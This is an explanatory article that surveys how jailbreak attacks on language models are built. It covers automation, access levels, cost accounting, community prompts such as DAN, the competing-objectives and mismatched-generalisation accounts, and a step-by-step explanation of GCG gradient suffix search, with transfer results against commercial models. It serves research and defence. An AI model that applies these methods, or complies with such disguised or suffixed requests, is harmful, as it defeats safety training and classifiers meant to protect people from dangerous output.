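# How jailbreak attacks on language models are generated: automation, access and cost

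## What an attack pipeline is, and how automation, access and cost are measured

A jailbreak makes a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The first jailbreaks to circulate, in late 2022, were prompts that people wrote by hand. Later methods automate some or all of the work. Some require only a chat window and patience, while others require a full copy of the model and many hours of computing. Comparing these methods requires some machine-learning vocabulary and care about what the usual metrics measure.

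A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens it computes a raw score, the logit, for each token that could come next. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Software then picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can be set to always pick the most likely token, or to draw at random and give unlikely tokens more or less of a chance. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, store what it has learned and determine the logits.

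Training changes a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. The gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the weights lower the loss fastest. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, choose a loss that is low when the model complies, and use the gradient to compute which changes to the *prompt* would reduce it.

Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a model that already works, and developers use it to teach refusal. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, which starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers. Developers often then train the model on people's preferences between answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). After this training,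 a model given a forbidden request is likely to produce the opening words of a refusal and unlikely to produce those of an answer, though the material for the answer may still be in its weights. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) contrasts jailbreaks, which bring out unsafe output that safety training was meant to hold back, with older attacks on classifiers, which push a model into an error.

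Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), put the definition in symbols. The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$, sends the result to the model $M$, and succeeds if

$$\text{Judge}\big(M(T(P_{\text{harm}})),\, P_{\text{harm}}\big) = \text{true}.$$

The judge, a person or a model, compares the answer with the original request and never sees the transformed prompt, which may look nothing like the request. This definition covers only attacks that work through the prompt, and Xu and colleagues deliberately leave out attackers who fine-tune the model. But some attacks leave the prompt alone and change the sampling settings or the weights. The broader term "attack pipeline" also covers these attacks. It means the sequence of steps that turns a forbidden request into an input,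 a setting or an altered model that yields an answer.

### The four-step loop and the degree of automation

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences against attackers who adapt to them, describes most adaptive prompt attacks as a four-step loop. A person or an automated system *proposes* candidate prompts, *scores* them by how the target model responds, *selects* the promising ones, and *updates* the candidates or the search method before the next round.

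Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method, searches without human involvement for a suffix, a short run of tokens to add after a request. The program uses gradients to pick candidate token swaps, scores each swap by its loss, writes the best one into the suffix and repeats. In the red-teaming contest that Nasr and colleagues held, by contrast, people did three of the four steps. Entrants typed their attempts, chose which to keep and decided how to rework them, while software ran the target and reported whether each attempt had worked.

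The degree of automation is the number of these steps that run without a person. This rough count can overstate how automated an attack is, because people may do their part before the loop starts. An expert may spend several days building a pipeline whose loop is fully automatic. In their automated search, Nasr and colleagues used one language model to write new candidates and another to grade them from 1 to 10, while an evolutionary algorithm chose which past attempts to show the writing model. All four steps ran without a person, but a person had edited the writing model's standing instructions. In a companion attack based on reinforcement learning, the researchers chose scoring functions to suit the different defences.

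Other pipelines have no loop. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the safety organisation FAR.AI, defines an attack as dynamic only if it searches iteratively against the target. A single rewrite by a language model that never sees the target's response is static under this definition, however much software went into it. The paper's own test set is also static. A program can combine its 67 building blocks into more than $10^8$ distinct attacks, all fixed before anyone sends them. An attack can therefore be automated without being dynamic. It can also be dynamic with almost no automation, as when someone keeps revising a hand-written prompt after each refusal.

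Xu and colleagues list attacks in a table with separate columns for whether a method needs feedback from the target and whether algorithms or human-designed rules mainly generate the prompt. They conclude that most attacks still rely heavily on human-guided strategies and that existing techniques "are not yet fully automated". The methods in the table date from 2023 to 2025, so the conclusion applies to those years.

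### Access to the target

How much of the attack loop a machine can run, and how well, depends partly on the attacker's access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With **white-box access**, the attacker has the weights and so can compute gradients, inspect internal states and change the model. With **score access**, the attacker can query the model and get token probabilities or logits along with the text. With **text-only access**, queries return only the text.

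Papers use different names for these access levels, and the disagreement is nearly always about the middle one, where the attacker sees logits or log-probabilities. Nasr and colleagues call it "blackbox (with logits)". *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a survey of 43 jailbreak methods by Zhou, Sun and Meng, counts log-probabilities as grey-box information. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, by Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), classifies attacks that use logits as white-box. The *SoK* by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), a later survey than the *SoK* by Xu and colleagues, defines black-box attacks as ones without access to logits. So a reader who sees "black-box" in an abstract can't tell from the term alone whether the attacker saw probabilities.

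The three levels also leave out some possibilities. In a transfer attack, an attacker with text-only access to the target develops the prompt on another model whose weights they hold, then sends it to the target. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. A provider can also grant or withhold control over the sampling settings, regardless of what outputs it returns.

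### Success rates and what they leave out

The standard result in this field is the attack success rate (ASR). *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 17 attacks on nine models, defines it as $\text{ASR} = n/m$, where $m$ is the number of queries and $n$ is the number that succeeded. Both numbers depend on choices that differ from paper to paper.

The judge determines $n$. Early studies judged an answer by searching it for set phrases, while later ones mostly ask a language model to judge it. Chu and colleagues checked such methods against human labels, found them useful but not ideal, and settled on GPT-4-Turbo, which labelled each response on three separate aspects. Nasr and colleagues are more wary because automated raters are machine-learning models that an attack can also fool, especially when the rater also supplies the score inside the attack loop. In one of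 their runs, the attacker model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing about the defence. They therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

The number of tries matters just as much. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, most methods got one answer per candidate prompt, but an attack that varies the sampling settings got fifty answers per question and counted as successful if any of them passed. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, at least one of $k$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.05$ and $k = 50$, that is about 92%. Real tries are not independent, so the true figure would usually be lower, but the same method can still have a 5% success rate with one try and a much higher one with fifty. In the contest of Nasr and colleagues on prompt injection, where hostile text reaches a model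 through a document or tool, the success rate per submission was often in single digits, but at least one entrant succeeded in every scenario that they compared with automated search.

Mia and colleagues argue that researchers should measure security against what a model already refuses without extra protection, and attacks need the same baseline. In the test by Chu and colleagues, Llama 3 answered 39% of the forbidden questions without any attack, so an ASR of 50% on that model greatly overstates the attack's effect. For agents, which plan and use tools over many steps, Mia and colleagues add that a low ASR on the final answer can hide unsafe behaviour earlier in the run.

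Even a well-measured ASR does not measure how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence can fail, not how hard it is to break. That is a sound way to test a defence, but their success rates don't show what the attacks cost or who could carry them out.

### The kinds of cost

An attack can require human hours, queries to the target model, computing on the attacker's side, and one-time set-up. These trade off against each other, so a method that needs little of one may need a lot of another.

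Writing prompts by hand obviously takes **human hours**, but automated attacks take them too. Nasr and colleagues criticise existing optimisation attacks for requiring extensive tuning. For one such attack, COLD, somebody has to set the batch size, step size, noise schedule and the constants that balance three loss terms. Hours are also hard to average meaningfully, because open contests attract both experts and people who resubmit at random, and the mean describes neither group.

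**Queries** cost money and increase the risk of detection. For both reasons, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a 2026 comparison of attacks and defences, gives each group of attacks the same query budget.

The main cost of white-box attacks tends to be **computing**. Nasr and colleagues calculate that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 evaluations, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. An attacker who runs these on their own copy of the model pays for the hardware, and no provider sees the queries. Sending the same number of queries to a commercial service would be slow, expensive and conspicuous.

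**Set-up** costs are spread across all the requests an attack is used for. If an attack costs $F$ to prepare and $c$ for each request afterwards, then $n$ requests cost $F + cn$, or $F/n + c$ each. Training a model to write jailbreak prompts has a high $F$ and a low $c$. A search that starts afresh for every forbidden question has a low $F$ and incurs $c$ each time. Which method costs less depends on $n$, and comparing them on a fixed set of questions implicitly fixes $n$. Preparation is most worthwhile when it produces a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most requests in a domain.

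Papers rarely report all of this, and the units they do report can mislead. Chu and colleagues found that a "step" meant a round of optimisation in GCG but a query to the target in TAP, an attack in which a language model grows a tree of candidate prompts. TAP's step count left out the queries to its evaluator. Chu and colleagues settled on one modification of the prompt as a common unit, with a limit of 50 per question, but still had to give GCG 500 of its own optimisation steps. Attempts by people and by programs are also hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues point out that an automated attack may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still finish sooner.

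One approach is to convert all effort to money. Timm and colleagues estimate the average dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. They count a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of the domains they tested. When the search finds none, they give a statistical lower bound on the cost.

### Two ways of sorting attacks by how they are made

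Two classifications, both cited in later work, sort attacks by how they are generated. Yi and colleagues first divide attacks by access. Their white-box category covers gradient-based, logits-based and fine-tuning-based attacks. Black-box attacks are divided into template completion (placing the request inside a prepared scenario, a set of examples or a piece of code), prompt rewriting (into ciphers, rare languages or variants produced by a genetic algorithm) and generation by another language model.

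Chu and colleagues, whose work first appeared as *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), ask first whether the attack alters the forbidden question at all. If it does not, and works only through the sampling settings, it is generation-parameter-based. If it does, the class depends on how the new prompt arises:

- human-based: someone collected it from the internet;
- obfuscation-based: a translation or encoding disguises the request;
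- heuristic-based: mutation, random search or a genetic algorithm improves it, usually from a hand-written seed;
- feedback-based: the method revises it in a targeted way, using gradients or a score;
- fine-tuning-based: a specially trained attacker model writes it.

The same attack can land in quite different company in the two schemes.

| Attack | Class in Yi and colleagues | Class in Chu and colleagues | Access to the target |
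|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: gradient search for a suffix | Gradient-based | Feedback-based | White-box |
| Random search for a suffix, guided by token probabilities | Gradient-based | Heuristic-based | Score |
| PAIR: an attacker model revises the prompt after each answer | LLM-based generation | Feedback-based | Text-only |
| MasterKey: a fine-tuned attacker model writes prompts | LLM-based generation | Fine-tuning-based | Text-only |
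| Generation exploitation: varying the sampling settings | Logits-based | Generation-parameter-based | Control of sampling |
| Retraining the target on harmful examples | Fine-tuning-based | None | Weights or a fine-tuning service |

The table uses "fine-tuning-based" for two different kinds of attack. In Yi and colleagues, the attacker retrains the *target* so that it stops refusing. In Chu and colleagues, the attacker trains a separate *attacker model* and leaves the target unchanged. These attacks have little in common in access or cost. The first requires the ability to change the target's weights, while the second can work against a model that returns only text.

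Even within one survey, "logits-based" covers two kinds of attack. The overview table of Yi and colleagues defines the class as constructing a prompt from the logits of output tokens. Some attacks in the class do this by reading the probabilities and adjusting the prompt until a compliant answer becomes likely. Others leave the prompt unchanged and alter how the logits become text, either by forcing the model to take lower-ranked tokens or by changing the sampling settings. The first kind requires an interface that reports probabilities, and the second requires control over how the model generates text. The random search in the table's second row uses log-probabilities and no gradients, but Yi and colleagues discuss it among the gradient attacks, apparently because it grew out of efforts to make them more efficient.

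Zhou and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that such schemes record how an attack is made but explain little about why it works, which leaves defenders patching one technique after another. They instead sort attacks by the weakness exploited. Two weaknesses come from training, which covers unusual inputs thinly and teaches the model habits of human behaviour. Two more arise during text generation, when long or distracting prompts can dilute the model's attention and each new token depends on the ones already written. Giarrusso and colleagues also classify attacks by mechanism, but their mechanisms are language strategies such as impersonation and persuasion.

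The complaint is fair for someone designing a defence, but the explanatory scheme has its own difficulties, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the quantities in their definitions can't yet be measured, and there is no principled way to divide an attack's success among several weaknesses. PAIR, for example, belongs under two of their headings. They also found that knowing which weaknesses an attack exploits did not show whether it was practical, so they added a second, operational classification that records how the attacker interacts with the target and which models the attack needs. One of their firmest statistical results is that white-box attacks on token-by-token generation are associated with garbled prompts and tend not to target closed models. Both patterns follow from how the attacks are made, which is by gradient search. The older kind of scheme is therefore more useful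 for questions of labour, access and cost.

Neither classification shows how automated an attack is, although Zhou and colleagues describe both as concerned with the level of automation, and Giarrusso and colleagues read Yi and colleagues as separating manual from optimised attacks. The template completion category, for instance, includes both scenarios that researchers designed by hand and FuzzLLM, a framework that generates and tests variants automatically.

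The access an attack needs does not determine how automated it is. PAIR is fully automated, with one language model writing prompts and revising them based on the target's answers, and it needs only the text that any user of a chat service receives. Generation exploitation needs more access because the attacker must control the target's sampling, so Chu and colleagues do not classify it as black-box. But it uses no gradients, attacker model or new prompt, and a person could carry it out by changing a few settings and reading the outputs.

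## Prompts written by hand, from late 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users soon began trading prompts that got past its refusals. The best known, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), told the chatbot at length to play a character with no rules. People posted prompts like this on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service divided into invitation-only servers. Others tried them, argued in the comments about whether they worked, and posted altered versions. One website, JailbreakChat, let visitors vote on the prompts. People did every step of the attack loop by hand, but many shared the work, so no single attacker had to do much of it.

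### A year of shared prompts

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They classified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on tags that users had attached.

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, and quickly transferred them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

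Many of the prompts are variations on a few ideas. Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits separating each pair of prompts, linked the similar ones and found 131 clusters. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts, and these typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The DAN cluster first appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and about a month later variants appeared on other forums and on Discord. Some Discord users, however, asked others to keep a prompt off public sites so that nobody would detect it. One cluster took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites.

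These durations measure how long people kept posting a prompt, which may be much longer than the prompt worked. The same applies to the paper's statement that one highly effective prompt stayed online for over 240 days.

Later collections rely more on software. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that scan Reddit, Discord, GitHub and Twitter/X, filtering posts first by keyword and then with a language model. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) merges 48 sources into a database of 445,752 jailbreak prompts, over 300 times as many as Shen and colleagues found. That count is a poor measure of how many ideas people had, because some of the database's source labels name attack methods, and a program can generate almost any number of variants.

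### Two proposed causes

Users found prompts that worked by trial and error. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why these prompts worked, and most later papers have adopted them.

Suppose a bookshop trains its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who did it, and adds that the reply must open with "The murderer turns out to be". The bookshop's training weighs against answering, but the model has also learned to follow instructions, and a request for a particular opening looks innocent. Once the model has written those words, a name is by far the most likely continuation, since in ordinary text an apology rarely follows such an opening. Wei and colleagues use the term *competing objectives* for this conflict between the safety training and the model's other training, which the prompt creates.

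Another customer asks the same question in Morse code. The model learned Morse code from the vast body of text used in its first round of training (pretraining), but the bookshop's examples of refusal were all in plain English. The model can therefore read the question, but its training in refusal does not carry over. This is called *mismatched generalisation*, which means that the model has abilities its safety training does not cover.

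To test the first idea, Wei and colleagues changed one part of an attack at a time, using 32 requests based on the developers' own safety tests. A prompt that told GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable phrase got it to answer 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting. That is seven answers against two, so the difference is suggestive at best. A second comparison showed a clearer difference. A list of rules that excluded the usual phrases of refusal worked on 25% of the requests, and the reversed rules worked on none.

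A comparison between two models supports the second idea. GPT-4 understood requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and answered about a third of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable because it mostly failed to understand such requests.

Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data won't remove either cause. For competing objectives they point to the training objective itself. In InstructGPT, the method on which they say GPT-4 builds, training maximises roughly

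$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)].$$

Here $r$ scores the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by human preference. The second term penalises the model $\pi$ for diverging from its earlier version $\pi_0$, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text $z$ well. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ balance the three terms. Only the first term can reward refusal, so there is a trade-off between safety and the other two terms throughout training, whatever the model's size.

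Yi and colleagues are more hopeful about the second cause, suggesting that models which handle more languages and codes may also be better at detecting attacks that use them. Both views could be right, because whether greater ability helps the defender or the attacker depends on whether developers extend refusal training to each new skill.

Wei and colleagues admit that the evidence for their account is indirect, because they couldn't inspect the commercial models or their training data. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a "prominent hypothesis". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second cause by combining techniques that a model resists individually. The two causes are hard to separate in practice, since the strongest attacks in Wei and colleagues' test exploited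 both.

### Inventing, filling in and converting

"Hand-written" covers three quite different amounts of work.

Inventing a prompt takes the most effort, because somebody has to think of a framing, try it, read the refusals and try again. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied 92 people of varied expertise as they did this, and then introduced a prototype to automate the process. Even picking good prompts out of a public collection takes time. Shen and colleagues found some very effective prompts in the small, obscure families of prompts, but describe the search as laborious.

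Filling in a template takes almost none. Many public prompts have a blank where the forbidden request goes, and using one is a matter of copying and pasting, or of one line of code. The experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how far this stretches. They took 55 prompts from the 11 largest families, had GPT-4 write 390 forbidden questions, and asked each question five times with each prompt:

$$55 \times 390 \times 5 = 107{,}250 \text{ queries}.$$

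People wrote the 55 prompts, and no new ideas from people were needed for the 107,250 queries. Attacks written by hand can thus be run in bulk, though a template sometimes suits a question poorly. GPT-3.5 readily wrote campaign emails when asked plainly but refused when the same request came inside a template built around a lewd persona.

The third kind of work, mechanical conversion, changes a request's form by encoding or translating it. A short script can do this to any request. In one study that Yi and colleagues describe, researchers used Google Translate to put English requests into thirty other languages. The method works only if the target model can interpret the result. When Wei and colleagues used ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, most of GPT-4's replies were too muddled to count as either an answer or a refusal. Conversion also added manual work, because many replies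 came back as encoded text with errors in it, so the researchers judged all of them by hand.

A script can easily combine conversion and templates by encoding a request and then inserting it into a template. The 67 building blocks that Timm and colleagues assembled in 2026 follow this division between conversion and templates, with 23 core strategies that carry the request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 conversions of text or media, and 6 fixed follow-up messages.

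Finding a prompt that works makes up nearly all of the fixed cost $F$, and the marginal cost $c$ is little more than the price of a query. For someone who copies a prompt from a forum, $F$ is only a few minutes of reading.

### How patching raises the price

Developers read the same forums, and the prompts became much less effective on GPT-3.5 during 2023. Shen and colleagues ran their prompts on three versions of the model from that year. The average success rate was 0.685 on the March version, 0.671 on the June version and 0.103 on the November version. Each version answered about 41% of the forbidden questions when they were asked plainly, partly because the set includes topics on which the model was lenient, such as political lobbying and financial advice. By November, the model was therefore much less likely to answer a question placed inside a famous jailbreak than the same question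 asked directly.

The November version also refused to add 1 and 1 when the request was inside one of these prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. If so, the safeguard responded mostly to the template rather than the request.

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, used the same prompt collection and found a more gradual decline in the success rate, from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. Much of the difference probably comes from the counting method. Takemoto tried 24 prompts on each question and recorded a success if any of them worked, so a few prompts that still worked could keep the success rate high. In November, asking each question 25 times without a jailbreak prompt succeeded for 34.4% of the questions, so the prompts added fairly little.

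Takemoto attributes this to the limited number of prompts people can write, which a developer can blacklist. Publishing the prompts speeds up the blocking. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, uses the 1,405 prompts from Shen and colleagues as data for building detectors. Keeping prompts obscure, as some Discord users asked, offers some protection, since three prompts from the smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November model.

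A patch doesn't change the effort needed to discover a prompt, but it reduces the number of requests the attacker can use that prompt for. It most affects attackers who rely on prompts discovered by others, because they must wait for a new public prompt or do some work themselves. That work may be much less than inventing a new prompt. Shen and colleagues found that simple automatic rewording restored part of the lost success, usually within ten tries.

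A prompt is also less useful if it works on fewer models. In 2023, prompts written for ChatGPT also worked well on models from other developers. Gasmi and colleagues tested 198 community-found prompts from early 2025 on nine commercial models and reported only limited transfer. If that holds generally, a new prompt now works on fewer models than it would have in 2023.

Because of this decay, Timm and colleagues expected public prompts to do poorly if copied word for word, so in most cases they kept only the underlying mechanism and wrote a new version. In July 2026, these rewritten attacks still worked well against some models. Random combinations of them produced a universal jailbreak for an estimated $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

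### The quality of jailbroken answers

A jailbreak is of little use if the model's answers are bad, and for some time the evidence suggested that they usually were. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes a trade-off between a model's willingness to answer and its capabilities. It cites an earlier evaluation of 38 jailbreaks, in which only two achieved meaningful success and kept the answers reasonably good. Both used a language model to write the prompts, which suggested that templates and ciphers weren't worth using.

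Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) revisit the question with newer models and better attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They work at Anthropic and tested only its Claude models. Of their 28 jailbreaks, 19 use a cipher. Fifteen of the 28 came from outsiders through the company's bug bounty programme, 5 from expert testers at the British and American government AI institutes, and 8 from published work.

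None of the 28 attacks requires a language model to construct. Most began as a person's idea for disguising or framing a question, and once that idea is a fixed rule, a script can encode the question and insert it into the template. Two came from automated searches, but they are now stored strings that a script attaches to the question. Zhu and colleagues could therefore run all 28 on five sets of biology questions and six model configurations, with ten ways of asking for the answer in each case.

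They measured the share of accuracy lost,

$$\text{degradation} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without it}},$$

using the best of the ten ways of asking on both sides. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6, set to reason at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Haiku fell from 64.6% correct to 39.1%, and Opus from 92.4% to 87.3%. The jailbroken Opus beat an untouched Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, on all five sets, so an attacker would get better answers from the strong model through a jailbreak than from the weaker one by asking normally.

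Much of the difference comes from how well each model reads disguised prompts. Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku could not, and in the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues audited, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers. Longer disguises also degraded the answers more. Wei and colleagues worried about this growth in ability in 2023, and here it improves the answer as well as the chance of getting one.

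These accuracy tests used only harmless questions that the models would have answered anyway, so the scores show only how much a disguise lowers accuracy. Zhu and colleagues used 25 harmful biology prompts to test separately whether each jailbreak gets past Anthropic's current classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations. The classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks, but one found by an automated search evaded them nearly every time. Quality fell much more on longer work. When Zhu and colleagues gave nine of the jailbreaks to a research agent that used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, its scores fell by 40% on average. They call that result preliminary, partly because the agent kept reverting from the cipher to plain text.

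## Gradient search over prompt tokens, from July 2023

People who write jailbreaks by hand try wordings that make sense to them, whereas a program can try any string of tokens and keep whatever makes the model more likely to answer. Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in July 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{90}$ different suffixes of 20 tokens. A program can test only a tiny fraction of these, so how well the method works depends on how it chooses which ones to test.

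### Optimising text before GCG

A language model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and small changes to those numbers change the output smoothly. An attacker with white-box access can therefore use gradients to adjust the embeddings that follow a request until the model complies. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this relatively trivial in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. But the adjusted embeddings typically don't match any real tokens, so the attacker can't enter them into a chat service, which accepts only text.

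GBDA (2021) and PEZ (2023) search in a continuous space and convert the result to tokens. GBDA adjusts a set of probabilities over the vocabulary for each position. PEZ adjusts embeddings, but it computes each gradient at nearby real tokens and rounds to real tokens at the end. AutoPrompt (2020) and ARCA (2023) instead swap tokens directly, one position at a time. AutoPrompt uses the gradient to shortlist replacements and then measures the loss of each one. ARCA improves the shortlist by computing gradients at several possible tokens, not just the current one.

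None of these methods reliably broke safety-trained chatbots. Zou and colleagues suspect that researchers had been working on a different problem. Most earlier work tried to fool text classifiers, where an attack only counts if the altered text keeps its original meaning, which rules out gibberish. A prompt used to attack a chatbot can contain gibberish as long as it produces a useful answer.

### Scoring a suffix by the opening of the answer

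Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in July 2023. It starts from 20 arbitrary tokens and changes them to lower a loss. The loss could have been the negative log-probability of a complete forbidden answer, but the attacker rarely has the answer, and any single wording of it is unlikely even from a willing model. Zou and colleagues score only the opening, a short agreeable phrase that restates the request. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input including the suffix, and $x^\star$ is the chosen opening of $H$ tokens, the loss is

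$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(x^\star_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1}).$$

Suppose the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The loss is then about 1.05, and the model writes the whole opening about 35% of the time. If the first token's probability is instead 0.001, the loss rises to about 7.9. A safety-trained model usually starts much closer to the second case.

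The opening of the response matters because of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. A user can ask for an agreeable start in a hand-written prompt, but the model can decline. GCG searches for any tokens that make that start probable. Zou and colleagues decided against targeting just one agreeable word, because a suffix could then succeed by getting the model to agree to something else, such as telling a joke.

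### One iteration, and what it costs

GCG represents the choice of token at each position as a list of 32,000 entries, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. It then treats these entries as if they could vary smoothly. If $g_{i,v}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the entry for token $v$ at position $i$, the predicted effect of replacing the current token $u$ with $v$ is

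$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}.$$

With the settings of Zou and colleagues, an iteration on Llama 2 goes as follows:

1. A single backward pass, which works back through the model's layers from the loss, gives all $20 \times 32{,}000 = 640{,}000$ gradient values.
2. The program shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 possible swaps.
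3. It draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlist. Each makes a candidate suffix that differs from the current one in a single token.
4. It runs the model forward on every candidate and measures the actual loss.
5. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, even if it is slightly worse than the old one.

The forward passes are necessary because the gradient's prediction holds only for small changes. Replacing a token changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which is a large enough change that the actual loss may be quite different from the prediction. The gradient is therefore used only to narrow down the candidate tokens.

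AutoPrompt also measures its candidates, but in each iteration it uses all its forward passes on one position chosen beforehand, while GCG spreads them over the whole suffix. This small change greatly improved results when Zou and colleagues tried to make models output 100 exact harmful strings, using the same number of forward passes for both methods. On Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama 2, the figures were 57% and 3%. PEZ and GBDA never succeeded on either model.

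Later tests suggest that the gradient contributes less than the method's name implies. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software toolkit for this kind of search, compared 14 methods on recent open models. A variant that replaced the gradient with random numbers ranked about the same as GCG. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, made the same substitution in attacks on a tool-using agent. Random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%. These attacks seem to succeed mainly because they measure many candidates, which is why searches guided by probabilities alone became competitive.

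Measuring candidates also takes most of the computation. A run of 500 iterations needs 256,000 forward evaluations but only 500 backward passes. Measuring every possible single-token swap would take 640,000 evaluations per iteration, or 320 million for the run, so the shortlist and the random draw cut the number of evaluations by a factor of 1,250.

The figure of 256,000 evaluations is for one request. To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. Each candidate can then need 25 evaluations, so a run can take up to 6.4 million per model. Hofer and colleagues report that a similar search against a small model with 4 billion parameters took about 1.5 hours for one task on an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip, and about 21.9 hours for an injection that works across 18 tasks.

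### The first results

For their tests, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. When GCG generated a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, it succeeded on 99% of them against Vicuna 7B and 56% against Llama 2. AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% and 45%, respectively.

On Llama 2, a single suffix developed on 25 requests did better than suffixes tailored to individual requests, succeeding on 88% of those 25 and 84% of 100 new ones. AutoPrompt reached 36% and 35%. The shared suffix may have done better than the tailored ones because its search tests each candidate on many requests and so uses far more computing.

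The result that drew most attention was that suffixes also worked on commercial models. Zou and colleagues developed suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and in one run also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then sent them to hosted services with 388 new requests. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Target | Request alone | One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
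|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column counts a request as answered if any of three short suffixes worked, or if the three joined together did. For Google's PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight sampled answers each time and counted a success if any complied. Even so, the attack needed few queries per request.

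### The parts that people still did

The loop runs without a person, but someone has to set it up, starting with a target opening for each request. AdvBench supplies these openings, and Hofer and colleagues had a language model write theirs, so this step can be automated. Choosing a good opening is harder. Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the stock phrase with the start of an answer from a jailbroken copy of the target model, Gemma 3 12B. By the median, the resulting suffixes worked on over 1.5 times as many new requests as those from the standard method. Changing the loss formula brought no consistent gain in the same test.

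Their most successful variant placed the request and the suffix inside a hand-written jailbreak template, and every run scored above 60%. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this success came mainly from the template, not the search. High success rates for "automated" attacks can therefore depend a good deal on human-written prompts.

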